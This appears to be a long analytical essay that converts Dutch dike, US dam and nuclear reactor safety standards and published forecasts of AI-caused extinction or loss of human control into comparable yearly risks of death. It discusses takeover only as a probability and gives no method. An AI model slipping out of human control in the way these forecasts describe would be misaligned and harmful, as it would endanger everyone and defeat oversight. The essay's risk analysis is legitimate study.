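# Spending on AI risk implied by one-in-ten-thousand-year protection standards

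## What one-in-ten-thousand-year standards require and the risk of death they leave

A one-in-ten-thousand-year standard requires a protective structure to withstand any event with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in a given year. The best-known example is the standard the Netherlands adopted after the North Sea flood of 1953 for the sea dikes of Holland, the low-lying and densely populated west of the country. Engineers of large dams and nuclear reactors work to similar yearly probabilities. These figures now interest people who study artificial intelligence because many published estimates put the probability of an AI catastrophe at several per cent over years or decades. An AI catastrophe here means human extinction, or the death or permanent loss of control of most people, caused by AI.

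The reasoning that leads from dikes to spending on AI has four premises:

1. Governments hold engineered hazards such as dikes, dams and reactors to a yearly probability of disaster of about 1 in 10,000, and often less.
2. Published estimates put the probability of an AI catastrophe at several per cent.
3. A society should tolerate no more risk from AI than it tolerates from those other hazards.
4. Where a risk exceeds the tolerated level, meaning the highest yearly risk that a standard or regulator accepts without requiring more protection, the society should spend money to bring it down, and more money the larger the excess.

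The fourth premise leaves open how to turn excess risk into a budget. A government could increase its current protection spending in proportion to the larger risk (the proportional rule), spend only as long as the expected lives saved are worth more than the cost (the value-of-lives rule), or spend whatever brings the risk down to the tolerated level (the meet-the-standard rule). These rules can give very different budgets for the same risk.

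The third premise, the contested moral step, has defenders. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a study for the International Center for Future Generations, Behrens and Özcan compare nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines and conclude that governments should treat advanced AI like other high-risk technologies, with strict limits on acceptable risk. They reason that AI could do irreversible, large-scale harm across borders in ways that are hard to predict. In the older industries, a public agency commonly decides how much risk is acceptable and operators must prove that their products are safe enough, while AI developers still largely govern themselves.

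Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, are more cautious. They favor setting a maximum risk in advance, partly because it makes it harder for a company to rationalize whatever risk it faces. But they think AI risks are extremely hard to estimate, and that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. They recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, which are limits on what a system can do. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still found no stable scientific consensus on these risks, and found that some emerging safety practices fit poorly with established risk management.

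Those doubts mostly concern go/no-go decisions about a particular AI system. An argument about total spending can be much less precise than a licensing rule, but it fails if it mixes up units, and the first premise makes that easy to do. 1 in 10,000 refers to the height of the sea in one standard, damage inside a reactor in another, and the death of a particular person in a third. A like-for-like comparison with AI has to separate these first.

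### Yearly, individual and societal risk

Yearly risk is the probability that an event happens in one year, given that it has not happened before. If the yearly risk *p* stays constant, the probability of at least one event in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

For *p* = 1 in 10,000 this gives 0.1% over a decade, 0.75% over 75 years and 1% over a century. *Flood Risk Management in the Netherlands* (Lodder, 2025), a set of slides by a senior Dutch flood-risk adviser, gives the same 0.75% for a lifetime. A "ten-thousand-year flood" can come in any year, and someone who lives for 75 years behind a dike built to that standard has about a 1 in 130 chance of seeing the water rise above the level the dike must withstand.

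When the yearly risk is this small, engineers usually multiply it by the number of years, which gives almost the right total risk. The shortcut is inaccurate when the yearly risk is large. A yearly risk of 10% gives a 65% chance of at least one event in ten years, but multiplying would give 100%.

Assuming a constant yearly risk is a simplification, even for dikes. *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences* (den Heijer, van Gelder and Kok, 2025) describes a saw-tooth pattern in which the probability of flooding rises each year, as land subsides and the climate changes, until the next reinforcement lowers it.

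Individual risk is the probability per year that a given person is killed by the hazard. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, gives it as a product of two terms:

IR = P(failure) × P(death given failure)

Dutch rules for chemical plants calculate individual risk for an average, unprotected person who never leaves the spot. The result depends on the place rather than on who is there, so planners can draw it on a map as contours around the plant. The same chapter converts individual risk into lost life expectancy. A person who carried an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 a year for life would lose about 117 days, compared with 11 days at 1 in 100,000 and one day at 1 in a million.

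Societal risk is the yearly probability of accidents that kill at least a given number of people at once. TU Delft illustrates the need to measure it separately from individual risk with the example of a car whose technical fault has a 1 in 100,000 chance per car per year of killing someone. A buyer might well accept that risk. Selling 1,000 of the cars would cause an expected 0.01 deaths a year, and selling 10 million would cause 100. The individual risk is the same in both cases, but the public may not accept 100 deaths a year.

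Regulators usually express a limit on societal risk as a line on a graph, with the number of deaths *n* on one axis and the yearly probability of an accident at least that bad on the other:

P(*n* or more deaths) ≤ *C* / *n*^α

The constant *C* sets the height of the line. The exponent α sets how much more strictly the regulator treats large accidents than small ones. With α = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times less likely. With α = 2 it must be a hundred times less likely. The Dutch reference line for hazardous industrial sites has *C* = 1 in 1,000 and α = 2, so an accident with ten or more deaths should have a yearly probability of at most 1 in 100,000, and one with a hundred or more deaths at most 1 in 10 million. Dutch authorities may approve a plant that crosses the line, but they have to justify it. (Regulators drew such lines for industrial accidents,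 and stretching them to billions of deaths is a large extrapolation.)

The value of a statistical life (VSL) converts risk of death into money. It is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, per expected death avoided. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay 100 dollars to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay 10 million dollars to avoid one expected death, so their VSL is 10 million dollars, roughly the value used in US policy. The VSL is not the price of a named person's life. It measures how people trade money against small risks, so applying it to larger risks requires care.

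### From a high sea to a drowned person

The probability of an extreme event differs from the probability of a death. One example is a storm surge that threatens a house behind a Dutch sea dike built to the old 1 in 10,000 standard.

First, the sea rises above the design level, which is the level the dike must safely withstand. The chance of this is 1 in 10,000 in any given year. The old standard dealt only with this step. According to Lodder's slides, the old norms were based on design water levels and did not measure the flood risk behind the levees.

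For a flood to happen, the dike must also fail. It may hold above the design water level, or it may fail well below it because water seeps underneath and undermines it or because its slope slides. *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands*, a Dutch teaching text, gives an estimated failure probability of around 1 in 100 a year for defences in large parts of the country, mainly because of such geotechnical weaknesses. On that estimate, floods were far more likely than the standard's headline figure suggested.

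Kolen and Nicolai (2025), in *BREACH-METHOD*, argue that such calculations overstate the danger. The models treat the start of the failure process as a completed breach. They leave out sandbags and other emergency measures, which can cut the probability of failure by a factor of 1.5 to 4, and the fact that a breach upstream lowers the water further down. Kolen and Nicolai apply the official method to the whole country with the dikes as they stand. It implies a flood somewhere in the Netherlands about every three years if each section of dike fails independently, and one every twenty years under the most favourable assumption about correlation. The last major flood from a failed primary defence was in 1953. At 1 in 20 a year, the chance of getting through seventy years without one would be about 3%, so they are probably right that the calculations overstate the danger. The record is much weaker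 evidence about any single stretch of dike, since one would expect seventy years without a flood at 1 in 1,000 as well as at 1 in 10,000.

Each Dutch standard applies to one stretch of dike, and there are 234 stretches. A country can therefore meet a standard of 1 in 10,000 or better on many of its dikes and still face a considerably larger chance that a dike fails somewhere.

When a dike fails, the water reaches the people who have not evacuated. The share who leave beforehand depends on how early forecasters can predict the flood and how crowded the area is. *Achtergronden bij de normering van de primaire waterkeringen in Nederland* (Slootjes and van der Most, 2016), the technical background report to the present standards, assumes that a fairly small share evacuates in the west of the country and a much larger share along the rivers.

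Last comes death, and most people in a flooded area survive. A mortality of 1% is a common working figure. TU Delft uses 10% as a deliberately cautious one. Slootjes and van der Most multiply the steps together:

individual risk = P(flood) × share of people not evacuated × mortality

If the dike fails exactly when the sea exceeds the design level, nobody leaves, and 1% of those present die, the individual risk is 1/10,000 × 1/100, or 1 in a million a year. Over 75 years, a resident has a 0.75% chance of being in a flood and a 0.0075% chance of dying in one, which is about 1 in 13,000. With the cautious mortality of 10%, the individual risk rises to 1 in 100,000 a year. A 1-in-10,000 standard therefore leaves a yearly risk of death 10 to 100 times smaller than the risk of a flood, before any allowance for evacuation.

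The Dutch government also used the formula in reverse, to work out how often an area may flood given a limit on the risk of death. If nobody's risk of drowning may exceed 1 in 100,000 a year, an area with 1% mortality and no evacuation may flood once in 1,000 years. If nine people in ten can leave in time, it may flood once in 100 years. A deep polder (reclaimed land below water level) where 10% would die and few could get away may flood only once in 10,000 years. The same limit on the risk of death therefore allows flood frequencies that differ by a factor of 100.

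### The levels in force

**Dutch dikes.** The law of 1996 set the old standards: 1 in 10,000 a year for the most protected areas, including Holland, and 1 in 4,000, 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 1,250 for other parts of the country. The 1 in 10,000 goes back to the mathematician David van Dantzig, who in 1956 looked for the flood probability at which the cost of higher dikes and the expected damage from floods add up to the least. As den Heijer and colleagues give it, the result is

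*P* = *I′* × *B* × *r* / *D*

where *I′* is the cost of raising the dike a little further, *B* describes how quickly higher water levels become rarer, *r* is the discount rate and *D* is the damage from a flood. The damage stands in the denominator. If a flood would do twice as much harm, the best flood probability is half as large. So 1 in 10,000 was the answer for one polder with a certain amount to lose, and the formula gives no support for carrying the same number over to a disaster of a different size.

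Parliament replaced the water-level standards in 2016. The new law, Staatsblad's *Wet van 2 november 2016 tot wijziging van de Waterwet* (2016), starts from a level of protection at which the chance of dying in a flood is at most 1 in 100,000 a year, and it sets a permitted probability of flooding for each stretch of dike. Most stretches have both a signal value and a lower limit. The dike's manager must tell the minister when the flood probability passes the signal value, and the lower limit is the highest flood probability allowed. Signal values run from 1 in 300, mostly along the Meuse in the south, to 1 in a million for one short stretch in Zeeland, beside the Borssele nuclear power station.

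Slootjes and van der Most explain that the stricter of two requirements, one based on individual risk and the other on a cost-benefit analysis, set the level for each dike, and that six places where a flood could kill large groups got an even stricter level. Around central Holland, where the standard used to be 1 in 10,000 everywhere, signal values now lie between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

These values remain the law, now as part of a general decree on the environment. Staatscourant (2022), the government gazette, confirms that they match the values of 2017. The decree, whose text the government's information service IPLO reproduces, sets the highest permitted yearly probability that a dike gives way and the land behind it floods. Staatscourant (2025) publishes changes for a handful of stretches from 1 January 2026. Kolen and Nicolai report that many dikes do not yet meet the new standards,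 which apply in full by 2050. Under a project decision in Waterschapsblad (2026), the gazette of the regional water boards, one board will, for example, strengthen a stretch along the river Lek to a flood probability of at most 1 in 10,000, with a design meant to last 100 years.

**US dams.** Most large federal dams belong to the Bureau of Reclamation or the Army Corps of Engineers. Both usually give 1 in 10,000 a year as the upper end of what is tolerable at an existing dam. The Bureau applies this limit to the failure of the dam, and the Corps applies it to the death of the person most at risk. Both add a societal guideline of 0.001 expected deaths a year, so a dam whose failure would kill 1,000 people should have a yearly failure probability below 1 in a million. This guideline corresponds to α = 1 in the limit line above, so it is less strict for very large accidents than the Dutch industrial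 rule. The agencies set these levels as internal guidelines under a federal dam-safety regime. Congress began that regime in 1978 after several dams had failed, including Teton Dam in Idaho, as Behrens and Özcan recount.

**US reactors.** According to Behrens and Özcan, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the probability of core damage, in which the fuel overheats and begins to break up, below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Its goal for a large release of radioactivity is below 1 in a million. The ratio between the two implies that the containment building and other barriers prevent a large release in about 99 of every 100 core-damage accidents. The commission uses such goals as practical substitutes for its broader aim that a nearby reactor should add no more than about 0.1% to people's other risks of death. Behrens and Özcan also report that France sets its core-damage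 level ten times lower.

Like the dike standards, the goals apply to each installation separately. The United States runs a little over ninety reactors, and if each only just met the core-damage goal, the country could expect about one core-damage accident a century. The goals may soon change. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to overhaul its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026, and the figures above predate that overhaul.

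**UK reactors.** The British regulator states its levels directly as a risk of death. According to Koessler and colleagues, it treats a risk to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". The Health and Safety Executive first published these levels in 1988, after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. Between the two, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until it can show that a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Behrens and Özcan stress that this test plays a larger part in British practice than the numbers do.

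### The same standards as a risk of death

Human extinction caused by AI would kill everyone, so its yearly probability is also each living person's yearly risk of dying from it. That probability should therefore be compared with the individual risk that the dike standard leaves, which is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, rather than with the 1 in 10,000 in the standard's name. Some estimates of AI catastrophe also count a permanent loss of human control without mass death. For these, the individual risk of death is smaller than the probability of the event, and neither dike law nor nuclear regulation sets a tolerable probability of losing control of the future.

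Which level within the range should apply to AI is partly a judgement about what kind of risk it is. TU Delft describes an approach that a Dutch technical committee developed for flood defences, which inferred tolerable risks from accident statistics. Mountain climbers run a risk of about 1 in 100 a year, motorcyclists 1 in 1,000 and car drivers 1 in 10,000. The committee's scale is much stricter for hazards that other people impose. It allows 1 in 100,000 for flooding, where residents benefit from living in a prosperous delta, and 1 in a million for a factory or gas station that doesn't benefit its neighbours. Advanced AI belongs among the involuntary risks, because most people have no say in whether anyone builds it. Its place among them depends on its expected benefits, with flooding the closer comparison if they are large and shared by everyone, and the factory if there are none.

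The method's obvious weakness is its assumption that people accept the risks they have run, when some may not have known about the danger or been able to avoid it. Still, the levels it produces agree with those regulators have adopted using other methods, so a reader who distrusts this one can use the regulators' levels instead.

The table puts every standard in the same unit. The first row assumes 1% mortality, no evacuation, and a dike that fails only when the sea exceeds its design level. The table also includes the average Dutch risk of dying in traffic for comparison, though it is not a standard.

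| Standard | Level as written, per year | What the level limits | Individual risk of death per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch sea dikes, old standard for Holland | 1 in 10,000 | Sea above the design level | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Dutch dikes, since 2017 | 1 in 100,000 | Death of a person behind the dike | 1 in 100,000 |
| Dutch hazardous industry, near homes and schools | 1 in 1,000,000 | Death of a person always at that spot | 1 in 1,000,000 |
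| US federal dams | 1 in 10,000 | Failure of the dam (Bureau of Reclamation) or death of the person most at risk (Army Corps) | At most 1 in 10,000 |
| US reactors, core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor | Damage to the reactor core | Well below 1 in 10,000, depending on containment |
| US reactors, large release | 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor | Large escape of radioactivity | At most 1 in 1,000,000 from such releases |
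| UK reactors, ceiling | 1 in 10,000 per plant | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| UK reactors, "broadly acceptable" | 1 in 1,000,000 per plant | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| For scale: Dutch road traffic | None | – | About 1 in 26,000 |

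## Published estimates of AI catastrophe converted to risk per year

Standards for dikes, dams and reactors limit the risk in a single year. People who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe usually give one figure for a whole period, such as the next decade or the years up to 2100, and some name no period at all. Converting their figures means running the formula for repeated years backwards. If *P* is the probability of at least one event in *T* years, the yearly risk *h* is

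*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*)

A 10% chance of catastrophe over a century is equivalent to a constant yearly risk of *h* = 1 − 0.9^(1/100), which is 0.105%, or about 1 in 950. Over a decade, the same 10% is equivalent to 1.05% a year, or about 1 in 95. Two estimates of 10% can therefore imply yearly risks that differ tenfold if they cover different periods.

It is easy to misreport an estimate's time window. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems share human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the period correctly in the main text, but the summary at the top has "this decade". That wording would shorten the period to a little over three years and roughly triple the yearly risk, to about 3%.

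The formula also treats every year of the period as equally dangerous. This is probably wrong for AI, so the yearly figures are best read as averages.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest report from the longest-running survey of its kind. Katja Grace leads the survey, which ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 and questioned people who publish at leading AI venues.

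*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round of the survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The organizers randomly assigned them one of three versions of a question about the worst outcomes. The general version asked for the probability that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no time limit. The median answer was 5%. The mean was 16.2% among 1,321 respondents, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reuses the question. A version limited to the next hundred years also had a median of 5%. Only this version converts directly to an annual risk, which is 0.051%, or about 1 in 1,950.

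The remaining version concerned human inability to control advanced AI, with the same consequences for humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean 19.4%. These answers are inconsistent with those about AI advances in general, because a catastrophe caused by loss of control is one kind of AI catastrophe and cannot be more probable than the whole class. Each respondent saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, but the comparison suggests that wording alone can double the median.

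The next round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, the median answer to the general question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. The median probably exaggerates the change, because many people answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move it straight from 5% to 10%. Across the three versions, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

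The general question has no time limit, so converting its 10% to a yearly risk requires assuming a period. Over a century, it is 0.105% a year. But the same researchers gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, would exist by 2042. If they were mostly thinking of the 18 years up to that date, the yearly risk is 0.58%, more than five times as high.

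*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a lower figure from a 2019 survey of 296 researchers. The median respondent gave a 2% probability that the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The rise since then fits with growing concern, though the questions and samples differ.

### Forecasters, philosophers and laboratory staff

Two of the most cited individual estimates come from the philosophers Toby Ord and Joseph Carlsmith, and Shulman and Thornley use both in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level general ability, at 10% over the next century. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not everyone dies. Ord multiplied a 50% chance that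 AGI arrives by 2120 by a 20% risk of catastrophe if it does. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith estimated a more than 10% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that can plan, strategize and outperform people in important domains. That is more than 0.21% a year.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, brought together domain experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* puts the tournament's probability of human extinction from AI this century near 3%, which was the experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4%. Over the 78 years to 2100, the two figures convert to 0.039% and 0.005% a year, or about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000.

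*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a later Forecasting Research Institute survey of a new expert panel, defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI capabilities advance rapidly by 2030, the median expert gives a 10% probability that AI causes such a catastrophe by 2100, and a 15% probability of one from any cause. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr dates the AI question to late spring 2026. Over the 74 years from then to 2100, 10% is equivalent to 0.14% a year.

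People who work at AI companies, or recently did, have given some of the highest estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several in a note. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, which converts to 33% a year (simple division would give 23%). Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going really badly, but he gave no date or definition, so his figure can't be converted.

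International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, was asked about a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. He called it "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". His answer is closer to not ruling out the figure than to giving his own estimate.

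| Who, and when | Event | Period | Probability | Yearly risk if constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 296 AI researchers, 2019 | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | None | Median 2% | 0.02% if spread over a century |
| AI researchers, 2023, general version | Extinction or similarly lasting disempowerment | None | Median 5% | 0.051% if spread over a century |
| AI researchers, 2023, time-limited version | Same | 100 years | Median 5% | 0.051% |
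| AI researchers, 2023, loss-of-control version | Same, through human inability to control AI | None | Median 10% | 0.105% if spread over a century |
| AI researchers, December 2024, general version | Extinction or similarly lasting disempowerment | None | Median 10% | 0.105% if spread over a century |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AGI | 100 years | 10% | 0.105% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from advanced planning systems | To 2070 | Over 10% | Over 0.21% |
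| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | To 2100 | Median about 0.4% | 0.005% |
| Domain experts, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | To 2100 | Median about 3% | 0.039% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years, given rapid AI progress by 2030 | To 2100 | Median 10% | 0.14% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction from AI | 10 years | Over 10% | Over 1.05% |
| Irving, 2026 | Human extinction from AI | None | About 50% | 0.69% if spread over a century |
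| Williams, 2026 | Human extinction from AI, given no regulation or slowdown | 3 years | 70% | 33% |

Many more estimates use the word "catastrophe" for smaller events. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, with catastrophe defined as something like a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual, which would be more than 2% a year for each. Covid-19 killed more than seven million people and would have easily passed that threshold, so these figures don't belong in a comparison about human extinction.

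### Why the estimates differ so much

Even without the expert panel on smaller disasters, the yearly estimates range from 0.005% to 33%, partly because people disagree about the risk and partly because they answered different questions.

The AI Impacts question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the 5% and 10% answers can't be converted into each person's risk of death without knowing how much of each figure is extinction. The 2026 panel's event does allow bounds on that risk. If a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people has a 10% probability, an average person's risk of dying in it is between 1% and 10% over the period, or roughly 0.014% to 0.14% a year. Shulman and Thornley make a similar adjustment. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, expect the population to stay below 9 billion until 2035, and multiply the catastrophe's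 probability by 5/9.

Some of these estimates are conditional. Williams's 70% applies only if nobody regulates or slows AI development, so someone who expects governments to act could accept it and still give a much lower overall estimate. The panel's 10% applies only if AI progresses rapidly by 2030. If the probability of such progress were one in four, and the risk were zero otherwise, the unconditional figure would be 2.5%. It is unclear whether Hubinger's estimate is conditional. The Los Angeles Times reports it without conditions, while Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, adds "without proper safeguards".

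A spending argument depends heavily on whether the risk estimate already allows for a strong future safety effort. If it does, it measures the risk left over after the spending, not the risk that spending might reduce. Most survey respondents were free to assume a strong effort or none, and they may well have differed.

**Question wording.** Researchers' answers about AI depend on how the question is worded, as the loss-of-control version suggests. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, but a 50% chance that every occupation can be automated only by 2098. The descriptions sound nearly the same, and it isn't clear why the answers are 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes a similar gap of more than 69 years in the 2023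 round.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes a more basic complaint, that asking about extinction promotes the idea that it is a real possibility. The complaint has some force, since people asked for a probability of doom are unlikely to write zero. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organizers say that they randomized the versions of the question to check for such effects, and that everyone also answered a separate question about "extremely bad outcomes". These steps help with differences between the versions, but they can't remove a bias that the versions share, because all of them suggest a terrible outcome.

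In the 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. The 1,580 people left after screening may be more worried about AI than those who didn't reply, or they may only be more willing to take surveys. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

Self-selection can have much larger effects. Visitors to a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a version of the AI Impacts question, about three times the researchers' figure. The interviews that include Irving's estimate have the same problem. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the organizers found participants through their own contacts, and members of safety teams are heavily overrepresented.

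Both the high and the low estimates have a selection problem. People who have studied a danger closely tend to be those who already thought it serious, while those who haven't may be unaware of the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. A survey of either group cannot show which effect is larger.

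In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most national security professionals, including former senior US officials and retired flag officers, put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuing global AI leadership.

### When the danger is concentrated in a few years

The yearly risk of a storm surge changes only slowly, as the sea and the land change, but the yearly risk from AI could change quickly. Hardly anyone thinks a chatbot from 2023 could have killed everyone, and most arguments for a high risk concern systems that don't exist yet. If those systems are the danger, the yearly risk is close to zero now, rises steeply when companies build them, and falls again if people learn to control them.

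A total probability of 10%, spread evenly over a century, is a risk of 0.105% a year. Spread over ten years, it is 1.05% a year, and over three years, 3.5% a year. If all of the risk falls within a single year, the risk in that year is 10%.

Ord's estimate already has this structure, because his 20% applies only if AGI arrives. If the dangerous period then lasts ten years, the yearly risk during it is about 2.2%, and if it lasts five years, about 4.4%. The plain conversion gives 0.105%, which is far below both figures but too high for the years before AGI arrives.

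Hubinger seems to have something similar in mind. Maxwell reports that Hubinger considers current risks low and expects the danger to come later. Hubinger's 1.05% a year is therefore unlikely to be a good estimate for 2026, even if his 10% for the decade is right.

The constant-rate model also overstates how much years without a catastrophe reduce the remaining risk. Carlsmith's 10% estimate covered 2021 to 2070. At a constant rate, five years without a catastrophe would have lowered it to about 9%. If nearly all the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet, the remaining risk is still about 10%. News that such systems are coming sooner raises the risk per year without changing the total.

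Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the most alarmed forecasters quickly moved their worst fears from perhaps a decade away to the next few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, in 2027. The article also says that many premises of these arguments remain contested, and that even most people in the AI safety community think the extreme risks are years rather than months away. The strongest new evidence, a report by the research group METR on faster progress at Anthropic, rests largely on data that Anthropic withheld from publication.

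How much the timing of the risk matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. A Dutch dike manager can't offset a year above the lower limit with several safe ones. By that standard, comparisons should use the peak years of AI risk, which an average over a century hides. For calculating expected deaths, however, the total risk over the period matters far more than its timing. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) takes this approach, modelling AI as a single risk that materializes once, after a period of 5 to 20 years. Its baseline is 1% over ten years. At a constant rate that is 0.10% a year, almost the same as Ord's 10% over a century, but Jones puts all of the risk within the next decade, which makes the case for spending much more urgent.

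Shulman and Thornley assume a constant risk per decade when they combine Ord's estimates for AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They acknowledge that the most dangerous period may be more than a decade away, which would make their figure for the coming decade too high, but they think better preparation in later decades partly offsets this. Assuming a constant risk is reasonable for the three combined, but for AI alone the timing seems too uncertain to count on the two effects cancelling neatly.

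### Opinions and measurements

An engineer might object that nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, whereas tide gauges record the height of the sea and reactor operators log every pump failure. Shulman and Thornley accept that there are no long-run frequencies on which to base an estimate, and Hinton says much the same. Dividing one number by the other would then compare a guess with a measurement, and the result would seem more precise than it is.

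The engineering figures are less certain than this suggests. Nobody has observed a 10,000-year flood level either, so statisticians fit a curve to the highest surges on record and extend it far beyond them. Systematic Dutch tide-gauge records go back well over a century, but even a 150-year record has only about a 1.5% chance of containing such a flood.

Small errors in that curve have large effects. Suppose the sea reaches a certain level once in 100 years and every further 70 centimetres makes a surge ten times rarer. The 10,000-year level is then 1.4 metres higher. If the correct figure is 90 centimetres, the sea reaches that level about once in 3,600 years, nearly three times as often as the standard allows.

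Reactor figures come from models too. Engineers list the chains of failures that could damage a core, estimate the probability of each link, and multiply. These estimates can at least be checked against a record. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged five cores, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. That is worse than the US goal of 1 in 10,000, though the worldwide record includes designs that no US regulator would have licensed. Dutch flood models, by contrast, overstate the risk. Kolen and Nicolai showed that they imply far more floods than the country has had since 1953.

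The engineering numbers are also extrapolations and can be wrong by a factor of several. But engineers checked the Dutch models against the record and corrected them within a few decades, because the country has many dikes and they face storms every winter. Forecasts of AI catastrophe cannot be improved this way, since the only observation that would confirm a high estimate would come too late to be of use.

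A partial substitute is to score forecasters on nearer questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute does, according to Insider.gr. This is sensible, although accuracy about next year's AI systems may not carry over to human extinction. The record on nearer questions isn't reassuring either. Shulman and Thornley cite August 2021 forecasts for four AI benchmarks. Within a year, the best results on two of them had fallen outside the range that the forecasters considered 90% likely.

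The probabilities also mean different things. A 1 in 10,000 flood probability describes something that varies from year to year, and across enough dikes and years, floods would occur at about that rate. Much of a 10% estimate for AI reflects ignorance about a single fact, such as whether anyone can reliably control systems more capable than people. The risk was always small if control turns out to be easy and always enormous if it turns out to be impossible, so a yearly rate of 1% doesn't describe either case well.

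Another difference is how widely the estimates vary. Even if Hubinger's estimate is treated as unconditional, so that he and the superforecasters are judging the same event, their yearly figures differ by a factor of about 200, far more than a factor-of-three error in a storm-surge curve.

The figure 10% also appears suspiciously often. Ord gives it for an existential catastrophe within a century, Hubinger for extinction within a decade, the median researcher in the 2024 survey for extinction or disempowerment at any time, and the median expert in the 2026 survey for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid. These are very different events, and some should be much less likely than others. People often seem to use 10% to mean "unlikely, but far too likely to ignore".

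Agreement on the figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. In an extreme case, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the typical answer was about 10%. Language models learn from what people have written, so their answers add very little to the human opinions behind them, and the paper does not treat them as independent judgments.

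A lack of measurement widens the range in both directions, so it isn't a reason to assume that the true risk is lower than the estimates. Treating an unmeasured risk as zero would also be a guess. Shulman and Thornley argue that the estimates don't need to be accurate for many purposes, because it is often enough that the risk exceeds some low value. That reasoning works for deciding whether to act at all, but less well for setting a budget that rises with the estimate, because any error in the estimate carries over to the budget. A dike manager can raise a dike and recalculate the flood probability, but there is not yet an agreed way to show how much a year of safety spending has changed the 10% estimate.

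## How far the AI estimates exceed the tolerated risk

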